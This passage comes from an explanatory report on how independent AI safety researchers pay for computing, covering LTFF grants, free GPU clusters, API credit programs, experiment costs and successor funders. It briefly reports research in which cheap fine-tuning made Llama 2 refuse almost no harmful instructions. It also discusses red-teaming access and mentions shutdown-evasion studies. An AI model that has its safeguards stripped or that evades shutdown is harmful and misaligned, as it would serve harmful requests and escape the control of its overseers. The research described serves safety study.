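Topping up a combined grant is awkward too. A researcher who runs out of computing money halfway through a project has to show the fund that the original sum was too small, which is hard to check without a separate figure for compute. At the earlier median, a new request would also take 29 days, while the researcher keeps spending down the stipend. The paperwork may be excessive if the project needs only another $1,000.

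A new applicant who wants to study shutdown evasion can learn that Lermen received $13,000 for three months, but not how much of that he planned to spend on GPUs. Donors cannot tell whether LTFF was paying mainly for people or for computing. Applying Li's 22 percent to the Lermen, Udell, MentaLeap and platform grants gives an estimate of about $91,000 for computing in total, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

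Most of these problems come from leaving out the breakdown, so LTFF could have avoided them without requiring separate applications. Li's entry breaks the total into two amounts in no more than a line. A fund could treat the computing amount as an estimate, let the researcher move money into or out of it, and ask at the end how much went on GPUs. The researcher would still face a conflict between experiments and income, but a stated computing budget would make it easier to justify spending on experiments and to ask for more when the money ran out.

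## Programs that supply computing directly, and what experiments cost

Some organisations give researchers computing instead of the money to buy it. They offer either time on a shared GPU cluster or prepaid credits for a single company's services. Neither can cover living expenses such as rent, but the bigger problem for the people LTFF funded is that most of these organisations expect applicants to belong to an institution.

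### Machine time

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a cluster of 256 A100s for machine learning safety research. Users pay nothing and get help from a support team. If every processor ran all year, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours, worth $4.5 million at the illustrative price of $2 an hour. That is about an eighth of all the money LTFF ever gave away.

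By 2025 an independent researcher had little chance of direct access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. The center had closed its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which it had meant primarily for professors because capacity was short. New outside users could get access only if they had an AI safety grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. All three of the foundation's AI safety calls for 2026 had closed by August, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), so under that rule newcomers have no way to get access.

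Several LTFF grantees used the cluster anyway. The center's list of supported research includes papers co-written by David Krueger, Simon Lermen and Aidan Ewart, and one by the same four people who wrote the paper linked to Clymer's $1,500 grant. If it is the same paper, free machine time may have covered much of the GPU cost, and the fund's money may have mattered less than its payout report suggests. Ewart's co-authors included an MIT professor, and researchers without an academic post probably usually got access by collaborating with an academic.

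Schmidt Sciences let applicants to one of its 2026 calls choose between money for compute and time on its own machines, and also offered API credits. This is sensible, since applicants usually know better than a funder which their project needs.

Public supercomputers are for much larger projects. *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from UKRI, the UK's main research funding agency, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. At $2 an hour, the minimum would cost $100,000, more than even the $86,600 attributed to Lewis Hammond. The call also favours fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research, so an alignment project would have to fit under a broad heading like "AI-driven research".

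The US equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, gives free computing to researchers who submit a proposal with an estimate of how much they need. San Diego State University tells its faculty, staff and students that they can apply, but this doesn't show that researchers without a university affiliation can.

### Credits from AI companies

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on subjects that include alignment, interpretability and misuse. They can spend the credits on any of its public models within a year. The company encourages early-stage researchers with few institutional resources to apply. But according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, only nonprofits and people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation are eligible, so an LTFF grantee working alone would have needed a host organisation.

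OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and credits arrive about four to six weeks after a review. Someone who applies just after a review could wait four months, whereas LTFF's median response time was 29 days. The credits stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again. The program was still taking applications in August 2026.

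A much larger OpenAI offer also requires an academic post. In July 2026 the company announced that 100,000 academic researchers could use its most advanced models for free through 2027, and that each could invite four collaborators from the same institution, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). ChatGPT access would help researchers write code and read papers, but an experiment that sends thousands of prompts automatically needs the API, which OpenAI normally bills separately.

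Anthropic had a program closer to what LTFF's grantees needed. In 2025 it gave free API credits to people working on safety and alignment topics that it considered high priority. The credits covered its standard models but not unreleased ones. In an earlier version of the application, researchers emailed Anthropic two or three sentences about their plans, some links to their work and the name of their institution, and could expect a reply within a few business days.

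Anthropic's AI for Science program is more generous but has a different purpose. It originally gave researchers affiliated with an institution up to $20,000 in credits for six months, with an emphasis on biology. In 2026 Anthropic raised the limit to $50,000 per project and opened the program to any researcher. The program already supported computer science, so an independent alignment researcher could at least apply.

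### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other funders. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services would be available to the projects, alongside grants of up to £1 million each.

The Alignment Project's smallest grants were £50,000, more than LTFF's average. Applicants had to name a university, a registered nonprofit or a company and supply its registration number, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It also mentions independent researchers among the applicants whose circumstances the institute would consider, so a person with a willing host or their own company may have been able to apply.

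The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on agreed milestones. An individual with a large cloud bill often cannot wait for reimbursement as a university can. Credits would have solved this problem for computing, but not for rent or food.

The first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or about 7.5 percent, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Funding totaled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. The timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from the deadline to a decision, which is quick for grants of that size. The institute said then that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but its later notice on *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

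### Have experiments become more expensive?

When people say that model access has become more expensive, they may mean that GPU-hours cost more, that tokens cost more, or that each experiment uses more of them. Any of these can raise the total bill, and heavier use can raise it even while both prices fall.

The grant-search company Granted puts the 2026 computing budget of an Anthropic safety fellowship at roughly $60,000 for four months, or $15,000 a month. At that rate, the $10,000 in Yuxiao Li's grant would last about twenty days, and one of OpenAI's $1,000 awards would last about two days. The figure is what a leading AI company provides for its fellows, so it doesn't show how much computing an independent experiment needs.

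Some important experiments have cost very little. In work on the Center for AI Safety's list, Lermen and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars of further training could make Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful instructions.

The kind of experiment probably affects the cost more than the year does. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot on 10,000 separate questions, sending 500 tokens and getting 200 back each time. At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million returned, this costs $45.

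Suppose the researcher instead tests an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and usually rereads all its earlier work at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads about 2.45 million tokens per attempt. A hundred tasks with three attempts each come to 735 million tokens, or about $2,200, not counting the cost of what the agent writes. Even if both prices halved, the agent test would cost more than twenty times what the questions cost at the old prices. Companies often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the gap.

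The price of a given level of AI ability can fall while researchers' costs stay the same, because people who study the risks of advanced AI often need the most advanced model available. But someone studying how training changes a small open model can keep using a cheap model.

The large fellowship budget is poor evidence that GPU-hours or tokens have become more expensive, since fellows who run agents all day would need a large budget even if prices hadn't changed.

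### One small project, paid for three ways

A project might fine-tune small open models for 500 GPU-hours and then have a commercial model grade 100,000 of their answers. If each answer requires 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens to grade, the grading uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. At the same illustrative prices, the GPUs cost $1,000 and the grading costs $600.

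| Support | What it covers | Cash still needed |
|---|---|---:|
| $1,600 in cash | GPUs and grading | $0 |
| $1,000 in OpenAI credits | Grading only | $1,000 |
| 500 hours on a free cluster | GPUs only | $600 |
| Credits and cluster time together | GPUs and grading | $0 |

The researcher with credits has $400 left over but cannot spend it on GPUs. Combining credits with cluster time costs nothing, but it requires applying to two organisations, each with its own eligibility rules and timetable.

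The project is tiny for these clusters. It would occupy the Center for AI Safety's entire cluster for less than two hours, and UKRI's minimum is a hundred times larger. Managers of a big cluster may reasonably decide that supporting a new user for 500 hours is not worth their staff's time.

If GPUs cost $4 an hour and the grader were five times as expensive, the total would rise to $5,000. OpenAI's credits would cover a third of the grading, and the researcher would still need $4,000. A researcher with cash would face the same price changes but could respond to them, for example by switching to a cheaper grader or running an open model on the rented GPUs.

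A researcher on a stipend of $5,000 a month receives about $1,150 a week, nearly twice the value of the grading. So waiting four months for free credits makes sense only if they have other useful work to do in the meantime.

In-kind support can provide the same computing for less money. A company's list price normally includes more than the cost of running the model, so $1,000 in credits costs the company less than $1,000 to provide. An hour on a cluster that would otherwise stand idle costs its owner little more than the electricity. A donor who gives cash pays the full market price. For a large project with settled needs, this saving could easily outweigh the loss of flexibility. For a first experiment costing one or two thousand dollars, the saving is probably too small to justify the application and the wait.

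### Depending on the company under study

Alignment researchers often look for faults in the products of the companies that offer them credits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety evaluations. Some researchers feared that a company might suspend their accounts or take legal action over their research. Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' own access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access.

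The terms of the credit programs partly support this worry. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold participants to their ordinary usage policies, and the AI for Science program makes no exception for people who deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Researchers whom OpenAI suspends by mistake can appeal, but they may lose weeks of work while they wait. People who hope for more credits may also choose less awkward questions, which outsiders would have trouble detecting.

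Paying cash does not remove most of this dependence, because the company's power comes mainly from controlling the model. A researcher who buys API access with an LTFF grant agrees to the same usage policy and can lose the account in the same way. Cash does let the researcher switch to another company, or run an open model on rented machines, where no AI company can cut off access. These options work for general questions about training or interpretability, but not for studying how a particular commercial model behaves.

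Funders can also use an intermediary between the company and the researcher. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and a government institute organised the reviews. The separation was only partial, because the rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria.

In October 2026, Anthropic began a stricter arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, giving six METR staff company hardware and roughly the same access as its internal risk team. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports but can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Critics still saw a possible conflict of interest and wanted stronger government regulation. An individual researcher could hardly negotiate such terms, but a company can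 provide free access without funding the recipient or controlling publication, as Anthropic did with METR.

Philanthropic cash may not be fully independent of the companies either. When LTFF closed, its managers said other funders were interested in using billions of dollars from AI company employees. A grant from such a donor still gives the researcher more freedom than credits would, if the donor does not try to influence the results.

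### The closure and the successors

LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, after its giving had already shrunk. Manifund counts only 20 grants worth $1.2 million in the public database for 2025, which helps explain why evidence of computing grants from that year is so scarce.

The announcement explained the decision mainly from one manager's point of view. When the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several large programs have since appeared. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Oliver Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons. The manager giving this account doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who want deep views of the field, because it leaves them little time for technical work or building organisations.

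Legal difficulties, which are directly relevant to independent researchers, were another reason. Many of the grants that most excited the managers also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These included unusual grants to individuals, grants to companies, and grants for work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had begun to limit what he would consider as a result. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

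About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, LTFF's successor at EA Funds. They said they could spend the money this way without significantly lowering their funding bar. One reader replied that conflicts of interest were inevitable in such a small field, because many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

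The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for LTFF available to individual applicants. It is always open and makes grants to people as well as organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It does not list computing among the things it supports, but LTFF had no separate category for computing either, and a technical project could presumably include it. The usual minimum may be a bigger obstacle, since Clymer's request was less than a sixth of it. The fund gives a response time of six to eight weeks but warns of longer delays, and it had not published any grants by November 1, 2026.

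Lightcone Commons can also fund individuals, and it expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform imported pending LTFF applications whose applicants had agreed, including any computing budgets. In November, applications were still open for a second round due to close in mid-December.

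The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (called the ARM Fund in earlier sections) contributed about $2 million to that first round. Researchers cannot apply to it directly for GPU money because it funds only projects that its managers find themselves.

Two newer funders are more explicit about computing. A German investor launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with a commitment of €50 million. The fund supports individuals at any career stage, lists initial compute among the expenses it covers, and aims to give a first response within 21 days. Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research and will cover API costs, but it pays only through institutions in the United States or Britain. For small sums, BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, may be the quickest option. It makes grants of up to $20,000 after a fifteen-minute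 application and decides in five days on average, though its description of the grants doesn't specifically mention compute.
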